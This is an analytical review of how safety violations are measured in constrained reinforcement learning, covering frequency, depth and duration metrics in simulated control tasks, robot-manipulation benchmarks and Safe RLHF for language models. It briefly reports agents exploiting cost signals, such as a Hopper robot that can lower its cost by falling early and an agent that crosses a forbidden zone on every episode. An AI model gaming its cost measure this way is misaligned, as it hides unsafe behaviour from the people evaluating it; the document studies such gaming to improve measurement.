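Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. But CPO's final policy has a mean cost of 8.28, well over the limit of 5, while WCSAC's has a mean cost of 0.01 and a higher return. WCSAC is clearly the better choice for training in a simulator, where long streaks of violations harm nobody. On a real machine that can't tolerate long violations, CPO may do less damage during training, but nobody should deploy its final policy.

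An algorithm can also have a low cost during training but a high final cost. On PointGoal1, CPO had the lowest cost rate of the five algorithms, 0.01, but its final policies had a mean cost of 42.6, above the limit of 25. That estimate comes from ten test episodes for each of three seeds, so it is very uncertain.

### A low score for crossing the zone

TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last two thirds of training on levels 1, 2 and 3 because its agent ignored the limit and went through the forbidden zone by the shortest route. Its return of −4.4 is far above the −11 to −12 that the best safe policy can achieve.

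On levels 2 and 3, the final policy had a mean cost of 9.00 both over all episodes and over the worst half, so the cost hardly varied between episodes. Nine consecutive unsafe steps out of 50 give a fraction of 0.18. The published EMCC for the last third of training is 0.18 on level 2 and 0.19 on level 3, which fits an agent that makes the same crossing in every episode.

Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this case and recommend reading EMCC together with the curve of mean cost. If EMCC is low and steady but the mean cost stays above the limit, the agent has probably stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy. The mean is necessary because a short violation that happens in every episode gets a good EMCC score.

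### Twice the violations, shorter streaks

PointCircle1, a Safety-Gymnasium task, shows a larger disagreement between the two measures.

| Algorithm | EMCC, first third | EMCC, second third | EMCC, last third | Cost rate | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 74.7 |
| CPO | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 13.2 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 182.4 |

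SAC-Lagrangian had almost twice as many unsafe steps as TRPO-Lagrangian, but a lower EMCC throughout. Its EMCC was also lower than CPO's from the second third on, although CPO had less than a sixth as many unsafe steps. Choosing by EMCC alone would therefore favor SAC-Lagrangian, even though its final policy has a cost seven times the limit of 25.

Batch size probably accounts for part of this result. On this task, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 20 episodes per batch, while SAC-Lagrangian collected one, so EMCC reflects roughly the worst 0.5% of episodes for the first two and the worst 10% for SAC-Lagrangian. Eckel and colleagues don't report EMCC for equal batch sizes, which would only require regrouping the recorded episodes.

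The task may explain the rest. The robot earns reward for driving around a circle that extends beyond the safe area on two sides. A robot that ignores the limit therefore leaves the safe area and returns on every lap, so its violations come in many streaks of moderate length. This gives it a high cost but a fairly low EMCC.

### Episodes that end early

On the Hopper task, an episode ends when the one-legged robot falls over, which can make the episode cost misleading. A robot that falls after 30 steps has a cost of at most 30, even if it was over the speed limit the whole time. A robot that runs for 1,000 steps and breaks the limit in 100 of them has a higher cost. An agent can learn to reduce its cost by falling early.

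EMCC corrects for this by dividing by episode length. The robot that falls after 30 unsafe steps scores 1, and the other scores at most 0.1. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower mean episode cost than SAC-LB but much shorter episodes. Its EMCC was higher (0.85 against 0.76), which Eckel and colleagues take as proof that SAC-LB explored more safely at that stage.

The gap between TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-LB is weaker evidence than it seems. TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per batch and SAC-LB collected one, and that difference alone could produce a gap of this size. The averages cover three seeds, and the published tables don't show how much the seeds differed. The order also reversed in the last third of training, when TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.24 and SAC-LB scored 0.90.

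Dividing by episode length also discards the absolute duration. A streak of ten steps in a 20-step episode scores the same as a streak of 500 in a 1,000-step episode. The motor from the first section burns out after five unsafe steps in a row, so either streak would destroy it. A streak of ten steps in a 1,000-step episode would also destroy it, but scores only 0.01. For this kind of harm, the streak length in steps or seconds is more useful than the fraction. Cost per step would also correct for early falls, but it doesn't measure how long any violation lasts.

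### Are long streaks worse?

Eckel and colleagues argue that long violations do more harm than short ones and also teach the agent less. An agent learns where the edge of a forbidden zone is by touching it repeatedly, but learns little about the edge while wandering around inside.

*Measuring Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Several Numbers Instead of One Expected Cost* assumes that longer violations do more harm, but doesn't measure this. Every unsafe step in its tasks has a cost of 1, whether it is the first in a streak or the fiftieth, so the simulated harm per step doesn't grow as a violation continues.

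The paper's results don't support its claim about learning very well. On levels 2 and 3 of Circle2D, SAC-LB had the highest or joint highest EMCC in the last two thirds of training, but its final policies had no measured cost. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC and never learned to respect the zone. On level 1, SAC-LB was the only algorithm to reach the corridor within the limit, and its EMCC was in the middle of the range. Five algorithms with three seeds each are too few to be conclusive, but the results give no sign that shorter streaks of violations lead to better policies.

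Eckel and colleagues planned to turn EMCC into a training objective. Later researchers used other approaches to study how long violations last. Three papers from 2026 measure violations during training, but none reports EMCC.

### Time to safety

*CSPO* looks at how long it takes the learning process to get back within the limit after it has gone over. With the ordinary Lagrangian method, the correction comes late and often goes too far. CSPO, the method the paper is named after, adds a temporary extra penalty while the cost J is above the limit d:

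effective multiplier = λ + α × max(0, J − d) / s².

Here s is the steepness, meaning how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the policy's weights, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. The extra penalty is large when s is small, and it shrinks as s grows to avoid overshooting. It disappears once the cost is back within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

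The team divided training into 500 epochs of 20,000 steps and compared the mean episode cost in each epoch with the limit of 25. Violation frequency is the share of epochs above the limit, excluding the first 30% of training. The team also reports time to safety, which is the number of epochs a recovery takes, and reward preservation, which is the return at the end of a violation divided by the return at its start.

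The table shows three of the nine tasks. APPO is a Lagrangian method with an added quadratic penalty. "Epochs over" is the number of epochs above the limit. The paper calls this the number of violations, but on Ant, 122 separate violations of 14 epochs each would take 1,708 epochs, more than the 500 available.

| Task | CSPO, time to safety | CSPO, epochs over | APPO, time to safety | APPO, epochs over | PPO-Lagrangian, time to safety | PPO-Lagrangian, epochs over |
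|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 66 | 4.1 | 116 | 7.1 | 112 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 123 | 4.6 | 139 | 14.0 | 122 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 40 | 3.2 | 84 | 26.3 | 110 |

On Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian were over the limit for nearly the same number of epochs, but CSPO recovered almost three times as fast. Dividing the epochs over the limit by the mean time to safety gives a rough count of separate violations, about 24 for CSPO and 9 for PPO-Lagrangian. On HalfCheetah, APPO was over the limit for twice as many epochs as CSPO but recovered in less than half the time.

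CSPO had the shortest time to safety on six of the nine tasks, and APPO had the shortest on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. The team attributes these three exceptions to CSPO's caution where the cost is steep. On Humanoid, for example, CSPO took 6.2 epochs to recover in steep regions and 2.3 in flat ones. The caution is supposed to protect the return, but reward preservation was slightly lower in steep regions on all three tasks, by 1 to 4 percentage points.

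All these measures start from the mean cost of an epoch. If episodes last 1,000 steps, an epoch contains 20 of them, so one very bad episode can push the mean over the limit. Policy D has a true mean of 10, but any epoch with one of its bad episodes has a mean of at least 50. About 18% of its epochs would count as violations even if the policy never changed, and most would be followed by a "recovery" in the next epoch. Policy C has the same true mean and exceeds the limit in about 1% of epochs, although one in ten of its episodes costs 100.

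Violation frequency also depends on how far below the limit a method settles. A policy whose true mean cost is just under the limit of 25 will exceed it by chance in nearly half of all epochs. On Ant, CSPO's mean cost over the last 100 epochs was 24.5, and it exceeded the limit in 123 epochs of training. On Hopper, the corresponding figures were 7.1 and 13. The low count on Hopper may be due more to the large safety margin than to CSPO's ability to recover from violations.

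Time to safety also doesn't measure how far the mean cost exceeds the limit, since means of 26 and 260 both count as over it. It is undefined for a violation that lasts until the end of training, because there is no recovery to measure.

### How often and how far over budget

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* also aims to stop the cost from swinging above and below the limit. Its method borrows from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering technique that estimates outside influences on a system and cancels them. Here the cost is the system, and the influences include noise and changes in the policy.

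The method also tightens the budget gradually. If the cost starts at C₀ and isn't yet rising or falling, the target after t updates is

d + (C₀ − d) × (1 + kt) × e^(−kt),

where k sets the speed. With a starting cost of 75, a budget of 25 and k = 0.1, the target is about 62 after 10 updates, 35 after 30 and 27 after 50. The method therefore tolerates some excess early on in order to avoid a sudden correction that would overshoot.

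The researchers report three figures for all of training: the share of episodes over budget, the "violation magnitude" and the mean cost. They define the magnitude as the mean excess among over-budget episodes. But one method on AntCircle has a magnitude of 0.62, with 11% of episodes over budget. If costs are whole numbers, every over-budget episode exceeds the budget of 25 by at least 1, so the mean excess can't be below 1. A magnitude of 0.62 would be possible if the average covered all episodes and counted those within budget as zero.

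The table below uses this interpretation. The column for over-budget episodes only shows the mean excess divided by the share of episodes over budget. All the methods are versions of PPO, and PID refers to the controller that PPOPID uses to adjust the multiplier.

| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Mean excess, all episodes | Mean excess, over-budget episodes only | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
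| CarCircle | Lagrangian | 47% | 15.9 | 34 | 33.5 |
| CarCircle | PID | 53% | 12.3 | 23 | 31.2 |
| CarCircle | ADRC | 21% | 7.7 | 36 | 18.9 |
| CarPush | Lagrangian | 68% | 21.5 | 31 | 43.4 |
| CarPush | PID | 62% | 12.4 | 20 | 33.7 |
| CarPush | ADRC | 42% | 11.7 | 28 | 29.2 |
| RacecarGoal | Lagrangian | 81% | 31.2 | 39 | 54.2 |
| RacecarGoal | PID | 72% | 27.1 | 37 | 49.0 |
| RacecarGoal | ADRC | 47% | 12.3 | 26 | 30.1 |

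ADRC went over budget least often and had the lowest mean cost on all three tasks. On CarCircle and CarPush, however, its over-budget episodes exceeded the budget by more than PID's. On CarPush, the mean excess was nearly equal (11.7 and 12.4) because ADRC's violations were less frequent but larger. A-Lag and Safe AD showed the same pattern in the first section. These are averages over five seeds that varied widely, so the overshoot per episode is only a rough estimate.

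The paper's main claim is that ADRC reduces violation rates by up to 74%, magnitudes by 89% and mean costs by 67%. All three numbers match the reductions relative to PID at a single setting in a sensitivity test on RacecarGoal. In the main comparison on the same task, the reductions were 35%, 55% and 39%. The tables also contradict each other for three of the four base algorithms, because the main table lists results under CarPush that the appendix lists under CarGoal. The PPO results above are the same in both.

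The researchers also tested some policies after training, on a swimming robot with a speed limit.

| Method | Mean cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 22.4 | 28% |
| TRPO with PID | 21.3 | 38% |
| PPO with ADRC | 16.8 | 14% |
| TRPO with ADRC | 19.0 | 12% |

All four policies meet the budget of 25 on average. If the violation rate here is again the share of episodes over budget, between one in eight and three in eight episodes exceeded the budget. Violation rate and mean cost rank the policies differently. With PID, TRPO has the lower mean cost but the higher violation rate, and the same is true of PPO with ADRC.

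None of these figures depends on the order of the episodes. A run with 1,000 over-budget episodes in a row has the same violation rate as a run in which they alternate with safe episodes. The paper's aim is to reduce oscillation, but it shows oscillation only in its training curves and doesn't measure it.

### Violations after a change in traffic

In the two previous papers, the policy changes but the environment stays the same. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* also changes the environment, in which a simulated car has to merge into traffic. The traffic switches between regimes that differ in density, speed, aggressiveness and sensor noise. After a switch, a policy that used to be safe may cause violations until it adapts.

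The method forecasts the next change, estimates its size, and compares that size with a threshold. The threshold is based only on earlier changes from which the agent recovered, meaning that it kept its average violation rate below a tolerated level for a set time afterwards. If the forecast change is larger than the threshold, the method penalises risky actions during learning, blocks them with a safety filter (a "shield"), or does both. The threshold doesn't account for how often the agent failed to recover from changes of the same size.

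The paper reports peak risk, which is the highest share of unsafe steps in any 1,000-step window. It also reports the average share of unsafe steps in the first 1,000 steps after each switch (the early violation rate) and in steps 3,000 to 5,000 after each switch (the late violation rate).

| Method | Early violation rate | Peak risk | Late violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
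| Penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The combination had the lowest early violation rate, and the shield alone had the lowest peak risk and late violation rate. These are averages over ten seeds, and the margins of error for the early violation rates of the three safety methods overlap.

Two rows of the table conflict with the definitions. Peak risk is the maximum over a set of 1,000-step windows that includes every window after a switch, and the early violation rate is the average over those post-switch windows. Peak risk should therefore be at least as high as the early violation rate, but it is lower for the penalty alone and for the shield alone. Some of these figures must come from a different calculation or different data, so the shield's advantage on peak risk is hard to trust.

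The early rate also doesn't isolate recovery from a change. In the main experiment, the traffic switches with probability 50% at every step, so a regime lasts two steps on average and a 1,000-step window contains about 500 switches. Without a safety method, the early and late rates are almost identical (6.9% and 7.0%), as one would expect if both measure the overall rate of violations. The paper acknowledges that further switches can occur within a window. Even in the slowest setting tested, a regime lasted 100 steps on average, so each window contained about ten switches.

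To measure recovery time, researchers would need to change the traffic only once and count the steps until violations return to their previous level. They would also need to report whether the car still merges successfully, but the paper gives no results for task performance.

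## Robot manipulation: how often, how deep and how long

When a robot arm carries dishes or opens cupboards, it matters a great deal whether it bumps something lightly or hard. A 0/1 step cost can't distinguish the two, so *SafeVLA-Bench* measures violation depth.

It covers 24 vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Some appear on two sets of tasks, making 27 entries in all. Developers trained most of these policies to imitate recorded demonstrations, but used reinforcement learning for two entries, π-RL-130 and RIPT-VLA-7B. The safety measures work the same way for both kinds because they use only the record of what the robot did.

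The tasks come from two existing simulated benchmarks that normally report only whether the robot succeeds. In LIBERO, an arm moves objects on a table, and 18 policies each ran for 800 episodes in four groups of tasks. In RoboCasa-365, a mobile robot works in a kitchen, and nine policies each ran for 900 episodes.

An episode is unsafe if it breaks any limit that applies to the task. The limits are 200 newtons for contact forces, 5 millimetres for the movement of other objects, 15 degrees for the tilt of an object in transit, 2 centimetres for slipping in the grip and 87 newton-metres for joint torque. The arm must also never touch itself. The tilt limit doesn't apply to the task of sliding a wine bottle into a rack, which requires tilting the bottle.

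### From newtons to a score

For a contact with peak force F, in newtons, the depth of the violation is

depth = min(1, max(0, F − 200) / (400 − 200)).

A force of 201 newtons has a depth of 0.005, 300 newtons has a depth of 0.5, and anything from 400 newtons up has a depth of 1. The other graded limits work the same way, each with its own threshold for a severe violation, such as 10 millimetres or 30 degrees. An episode's score is the largest depth it reaches on any limit. The Violation Severity Index (VSI) is the mean score over all episodes, which again equals the share of unsafe episodes times their mean score.

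These scores let an evaluator average newtons with millimetres, but equal scores don't mean equal harm. Pushing a salt shaker 10 millimetres aside scores the same as hitting a shelf with 400 newtons. The team took the 400-newton figure from a technical specification for robots that work beside people, and calls this choice a heuristic. The specification allows twice as much force in a brief contact as in a sustained one.

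The cap at 1 also hides differences among the worst violations, since 400 and 2,000 newtons get the same score. On LIBERO, the robot completed the task but broke a limit in 17.9% of episodes, and in 7.1% it did so with the maximum score of 1.

### Nearly the same index, different behaviour

The table shows seven of the 18 LIBERO entries. The last column is the VSI divided by the share of unsafe episodes. Its values are approximate because they come from rounded averages over the four groups of tasks.

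| Policy | Success | Unsafe episodes | VSI | Mean depth among unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 22.6% | 0.174 | 0.77 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 28.0% | 0.169 | 0.60 |
| π0-FAST | 86.6% | 28.2% | 0.214 | 0.76 |
| π0 | 93.9% | 22.5% | 0.140 | 0.62 |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 18.0% | 0.104 | 0.58 |
| π-RL-130 | 93.0% | 23.6% | 0.135 | 0.57 |
| RIPT-VLA-7B | 97.1% | 21.8% | 0.122 | 0.56 |

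OpenVLA-7B and GR00T-N1.7 look equally safe by VSI, but the division shows that GR00T-N1.7 breaks limits more often, while OpenVLA-7B exceeds them by more when it does break them. OpenVLA-7B and π0 are unsafe equally often but differ in how far they exceed the limits, which a table with only the share of unsafe episodes would hide.

More than half of the gap in depth between OpenVLA-7B and GR00T-N1.7 comes from episodes in which the arm touches itself. The benchmark has no graded scale for this, so every such episode gets the maximum score of 1. This happened in about 7.1% of OpenVLA-7B's episodes and 1.1% of GR00T-N1.7's. Without those episodes, the mean depth among unsafe episodes is about 0.66 for OpenVLA-7B and 0.59 for GR00T-N1.7, so OpenVLA-7B's higher depth doesn't mean that it hits things much harder.

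The same is true of π0-FAST and of SmolVLA, which isn't in the table. Both have a mean depth of about 0.76, and with both the robot touches itself in about 8% of episodes. Without those episodes, their mean depth falls to about 0.65, the same as for π0.5, with which the robot almost never touches itself. Two numbers are therefore better than one here, but a reader still needs the rates for each limit, which the team publishes, to see what makes up the depth.

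The two policies trained with reinforcement learning rank near the middle on frequency and among the lowest on depth. Two policies are too few to credit the training method. The team also points out that current training does not penalise unsafe routes to the goal.

Splitting the VSI into the share of unsafe episodes and their mean depth can also show what a change in training achieved. The team collected 1,600 episodes from π0.5 on one group of LIBERO tasks and found 607 pairs in which both attempts started from the same state and succeeded, but only one was safe. It then trained the policy to prefer the safe attempt. On average over three training runs, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 15.0% to 9.2% and the VSI from 0.107 to 0.060. The mean depth among unsafe episodes fell only from about 0.71 to 0.65, so the VSI fell mostly because fewer episodes were unsafe.

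Another method labelled each training episode as good or bad, partly by severity, and instructed the policy to produce good ones. The share of unsafe episodes barely changed, from 15.0% to 16.0%, but the VSI rose to 0.151, which implies a mean depth of about 0.94. The violations had become much deeper, which could not be seen from their frequency alone. This result comes from a single training run with 32 unsafe test episodes.

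### Fewest unsafe successes, worst index

On RoboCasa-365, π0 has the lowest rate of unsafe successes, at 12.3% of all episodes, but the worst VSI, at 0.318. The two figures cover different episodes, so the low rate does not mean that π0 rarely breaks a limit. An unsafe success requires completing the task, which π0 did in only 32.4% of episodes. The VSI also includes failures, and about 65% of π0's failures broke a limit.

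Overall, π0 was unsafe in 55.9% of episodes, more than most of the other policies. This partly explains its high VSI, and depth explains the rest. GR00T-N1.5 was unsafe in 59.3% of episodes but had a VSI of only 0.268, because its unsafe episodes had a mean depth of about 0.45, compared with 0.57 for π0.

### A hard impact lasts one step

The team also measured how long each kind of violation lasts. The simulators record 20 control steps per second, so one step is 0.05 seconds. The table gives medians among episodes that broke the relevant limit.

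| Violation | Longest streak, LIBERO | Longest streak, RoboCasa-365 | Share of steps, LIBERO | Share of steps, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force above 200 N | 1 step | 4 steps | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Other object moved over 5 mm | 42 steps | 47 steps | 31.1% | 19.6% |
| Carried object tilted over 15° | 24 steps | 57 steps | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Arm touching itself | 20 steps | 8 steps | 5.4% | 2.4% |

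Force violations typically last a fifth of a second or less, because the force of an impact rises and falls quickly. An object the arm pushes aside stays there, since the robot has no reason to put it back, so the length of that violation mostly reflects how early in the episode the push came, not how much damage it did.

Ranking by duration would make a hard impact look minor. Suppose one robot hits a cupboard with 500 newtons for one step, and another nudges a salt shaker by 6 millimetres and leaves it there for 42 steps. With a 0/1 step cost, the impact has a total cost of 1 and the nudge has a total cost of 42. The depth scores are 1 for the impact and 0.2 for the nudge.

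If the designer adds up the depth over all steps, the nudge still scores worse than the impact, at 8.4 against 1. Removing the cap raises the impact's score only to 1.5. If the designer also squares the depth, the impact scores 2.25 and the nudge about 1.7, which reverses the order. The ranking of these two events therefore depends on how the designer combines depth with time.

For other hazards, duration is the better guide. A cup tilted 20 degrees for one step may lose a few drops, but if it stays at that angle for 57 steps, or almost three seconds, it could lose much of its contents, even though both episodes have a depth of 0.33. Some force violations also last longer than others. In a tenth of the LIBERO episodes with too much force, the force was above the limit for at least a sixth of the time, which suggests steady pressing rather than an impact.

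### How much depends on the limit

The team re-scored the same episodes with different limits. Force made the largest difference.

| Force limit | Unsafe episodes, LIBERO | VSI, LIBERO | Unsafe episodes, RoboCasa-365 | VSI, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 39.1% | 0.270 | 73.7% | 0.541 |
| 200 N | 21.9% | 0.139 | 50.9% | 0.251 |
| 500 N | 13.0% | 0.092 | 23.2% | 0.070 |

With a limit of 200 newtons, the average VSI on RoboCasa-365 is nearly twice that on LIBERO, but with a limit of 500 newtons it is lower. The two benchmarks use different robots and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but the reversal shows that an absolute VSI means little unless its limits are stated.

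Rankings of policies within one benchmark are more stable. Over six moderate changes to the limits, Kendall's τ averaged 0.84, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and about 0 means that they are unrelated. That average includes cases in which the change affected no policy, for example because no robot came near the torque limit. Without those cases, it is 0.75.

First place is less stable. With a force limit of 500 newtons, a different policy ranked first for safety, or the winner tied for first, in all four LIBERO groups and on RoboCasa-365.

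Counting a force violation only if it lasted at least two steps in a row removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. Such a rule could remove simulator noise, but it would also remove real, brief impacts.

It is difficult to know which of these the rule removes, because the simulator calculates contact forces only once per step. This smooths out short peaks, and the team warns that the resulting magnitudes are partly artefacts. The simulator measures depth least reliably for impacts, where depth matters most.

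Policies may be unable to meet the limits on some tasks. In one RoboCasa-365 task, the robot takes an object out of a drawer and puts it on the counter, and every successful attempt by every policy broke a limit. The results don't show whether the task requires that much contact, in which case the limit is wrong for it, or whether no current policy has learned to do it gently.

The team also tried one policy on a real, low-cost arm, which put an object in a box in 26 of 40 attempts. In four of those 26, the object slipped or fell from the gripper too early but still landed in the box. With so few attempts, the true share of successes that are unsafe could be from about 6% to 34%. The test didn't measure how deep the violations were, because the arm had no suitable force sensors and a member of the team judged each attempt from video.

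### What to divide by

In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) also count violations per opportunity, because longer episodes are less often free of violations. They tested seven policies, five on both RoboCasa (50 tasks) and LIBERO (40 tasks) and two on LIBERO only, with 50 episodes per task.

Many of their rules concern the order of events. A robot that has picked up an object must hold it steadily until releasing it, and one that has touched raw food must not touch clean dishes before a cleaning step. They count a triggered event each time a rule becomes relevant, for example when a grasp begins. If the robot breaks the rule, the monitor records the violation and resumes checking once the robot has recovered. They can therefore count several violations in one episode and measure how long each lasts.

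Violations and the steps spent in violation are reported per triggered event as well as per episode. With N triggered events, V violations and U steps spent in violation, the per-event figures are V/N and U/N. On RoboCasa, the share of episodes with at least one violation rose from 12% on single-skill tasks to 60% on the longest tasks, and V/N rose from about 0.03 to 0.075.

A simple model can relate these two increases. If a short task has four independent chances for a violation, each with a probability of 3%, then 11% of episodes are unsafe. With twelve chances at 3%, 31% are unsafe, and with twelve at 7.5%, 61% are. In this model, the greater number of chances explains only part of the increase, and the rest comes from the robot handling each chance less reliably. Real episodes contain many more chances, but their violations cluster. On RoboCasa, a robot that broke a collision rule broke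 it an average of three to four and a half times in the same episode.

Exposure per triggered event fell as tasks got longer, but the violations may not have become shorter in seconds, because Huang and colleagues measure exposure as a share of the episode. A 20-step violation takes up 10% of a 200-step episode but only 2% of a 1,000-step one. The total share of the episode that the robot spent in violation did not fall.

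Dividing by steps has a similar weakness. If a robot takes twice as long over the same task but makes the same brief impacts, its fraction of unsafe steps halves even though it is no gentler.

Counting opportunities can also mislead. Huang and colleagues give an unintended contact as an example of a triggered event, so a policy that often brushes against things without breaking the rule has a larger denominator and a lower rate. On tasks of similar complexity, failed episodes had more triggered events than successful ones, because the robot retried, regrasped and bumped into more things. But a robot that stalls early may trigger few rules and look safe only because it had few chances to break them. Huang and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of a task's rules that the robot triggers at least once.

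A rate over all opportunities can also hide changes in what goes wrong. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of GR00T N1.5 that were trained differently. Success rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per triggered event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. But violations of the rule on stable grasps fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per opportunity, and failures to get an object into its intended container rose from 0.038 to 0.082. Neither change shows in the overall rate, because collisions and unsafe starts to an action make up 88% of all triggered events.

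The policies in their study ranked the same by share of unsafe episodes as by rate per triggered event. But the choice of denominator can reverse a comparison, as it does for two policies in *SafeVLA-Bench*. The figures come from its RoboCasa-365 results, and the last row divides the number of unsafe episodes by the number of successful ones.

| Measure | π0 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 32.4% | 81.9% |
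| Unsafe successes, share of all episodes | 12.3% | 37.7% |
| Unsafe successes, share of successes | 38% | 46% |
| Unsafe episodes, share of all episodes | 56% | 50% |
| Unsafe episodes per completed task | 1.7 | 0.6 |

π0 looks three times as safe as Xiaomi-Robotics-1 by the first measure of safety in the table, but almost three times as bad per completed task. If the owner lets the robot try until it succeeds, and each attempt is like those in the test, π0 needs about three attempts on average and breaks a limit in 1.7 of them. In that case, the number per completed task is the one that matters to the owner. If a person takes over after the first failure, the share of all episodes is more useful.

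Counting unsafe episodes per completed task also helps identify when a policy avoids violations mainly by achieving less. In an exploratory test, Huang and colleagues added a long list of safety instructions to one policy's prompt. The share of episodes with a violation fell from 71.8% to 65.1%, but the success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%, so unsafe episodes per completed task rose from 1.6 to 9.4. Elsewhere they report quite different rates for the same policy without the extra instructions, so the exact values are uncertain.

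Their results depend on thresholds too. A reviewer checked all 81 violations that the monitor found in human demonstrations, plus 19 cases in which it found none, and agreed with every verdict. Changing six of the seven thresholds did not affect this agreement. The seventh sets how long forbidden contact can last before the monitor counts it as a violation, and raising it from the usual 20 steps (one second) to 40 reduced agreement to 75%. However, human demonstrations rarely break the rules, so this is an easier test than re-scoring the policies' own episodes, as *SafeVLA-Bench* did.

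That one-second tolerance is also much longer than a typical force violation in *SafeVLA-Bench*. If a robot hits a cupboard hard and pulls back at once, the contact could count as harmless under Huang and colleagues' rule and still reach the maximum depth in *SafeVLA-Bench*.

### Time spent close to a limit

A robot can also stay within every limit but come dangerously close to one. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) include such near misses in *ForesightSafety-VLA*. They built 66 simulated tasks with hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and table edges.

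Each type of hazard has a safety margin q, calculated at every step, such as the distance to a hot pan minus the minimum safe distance. A negative margin is a violation, and a margin between 0 and a small positive value ε is a warning. Risk exposure time is the number of steps on which at least one margin is below ε, so it includes warnings and violations.

In one episode, a robot lifted a pot successfully but spent 62% of the time in a warning or violation zone. It was too close to a spatial boundary for about 60% of the episode and briefly crossed it. It was too close to a heat source for about 40% but never crossed the heat limit. Force was a concern for 5%. These shares add up to more than 62% because some steps involved more than one hazard.

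A count of violations would record only the brief boundary crossing and miss the long time near the heat. But exposure time doesn't show how close the robot came, because a step just inside the warning zone counts as much as a step in contact with the pan. Lyu and colleagues give exposure times only for this episode, so the measure can't yet show which policy spends less time near danger.

The comparisons use cumulative safety cost (CC). At each step, CC adds a cost that grows as the margin falls further below ε, with a separate weight for each hazard. Because CC combines depth with duration, a short, deep violation can get the same score as a long, shallow one, which is the same difficulty as in the example of the impact and the nudged salt shaker.

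Their safety-adjusted success rate combines this cost with success. Each episode of T steps contributes

exp(−λ × CC / T)

if the robot succeeds without a violation, and 0 otherwise. The score is the mean over all episodes, and λ sets how heavily near misses count. With their setting of λ = 1, a safe success with an average cost of 0.2 per step counts as 0.82 of a success. The table shows their four main policies. The last column is the adjusted rate divided by the share of safe successes, which gives the average credit for a safe success.

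| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Unsafe failure | Adjusted success rate | Credit per safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| RDT | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| DP | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| ACT | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The adjusted rate is again a product of a frequency and an average, so a rate of 0.20 could mean 20% safe successes with full credit or 40% with half credit each. The score also treats all failures alike. If every unsafe failure by ACT became a harmless one, its adjusted rate would still be 0.12. Lyu and colleagues use the adjusted rate only as a secondary summary and rely mainly on the separate outcomes and the cumulative cost.

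A credit of 0.60 means that ACT's safe successes had an average cost per step of about 0.5 or more. This doesn't fit the published average of 0.39 over all its episodes, because episodes without violations should normally have a lower cost than the average. The two figures may use different normalisations, so it would be unwise to calculate one from the other.

OpenVLA-oft is better than the other three policies on every measure in the table. One in eight of its successes was unsafe, compared with three in eight for ACT. Lyu and colleagues conclude that more capable policies are generally safer. Huang and colleagues found the same on LIBERO, where policies with higher success had fewer violations per triggered event. On RoboCasa, they found no clear relationship between the two among five policies.

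In *SafeVLA-Bench*, five of the RoboCasa-365 policies had success rates from 43% to 82%, but 45% to 48% of each policy's successes were unsafe. Success rate is therefore not a reliable substitute for measuring safety, even where the two are correlated.

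## Language models trained under an average-harm limit

A designer can write a rule that turns a robot's forces and positions into a cost, but no simple rule can determine whether a paragraph is harmful. Researchers therefore usually train a second network to score a language model's answers. These scores can be negative, which changes what the average cost means.

The method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat assistants. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If one score covers both helpfulness and safety, the two can conflict, since the safest answer to a dangerous question is often a refusal.

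Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model. The cost model gives a positive cost to answers it classes as unsafe and a negative cost to those it classes as safe.

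Each answer is a separate episode with a single cost C for the whole text, so there are no unsafe streaks to measure, only frequency and severity.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every answer. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limited the mean instead:

E[C] ≤ d,

where the budget d can be zero or negative. Training uses the Lagrangian method described earlier.

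Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model. From the second round on, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added those prompts to the training data. According to human labels, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Harmful answers can therefore become much less frequent when training limits only average harm, although the added prompts probably contributed too. The researchers could show this only because they measured the frequency separately.

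The approach is still standard. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a limit on expected harmfulness as its constraint for language models.

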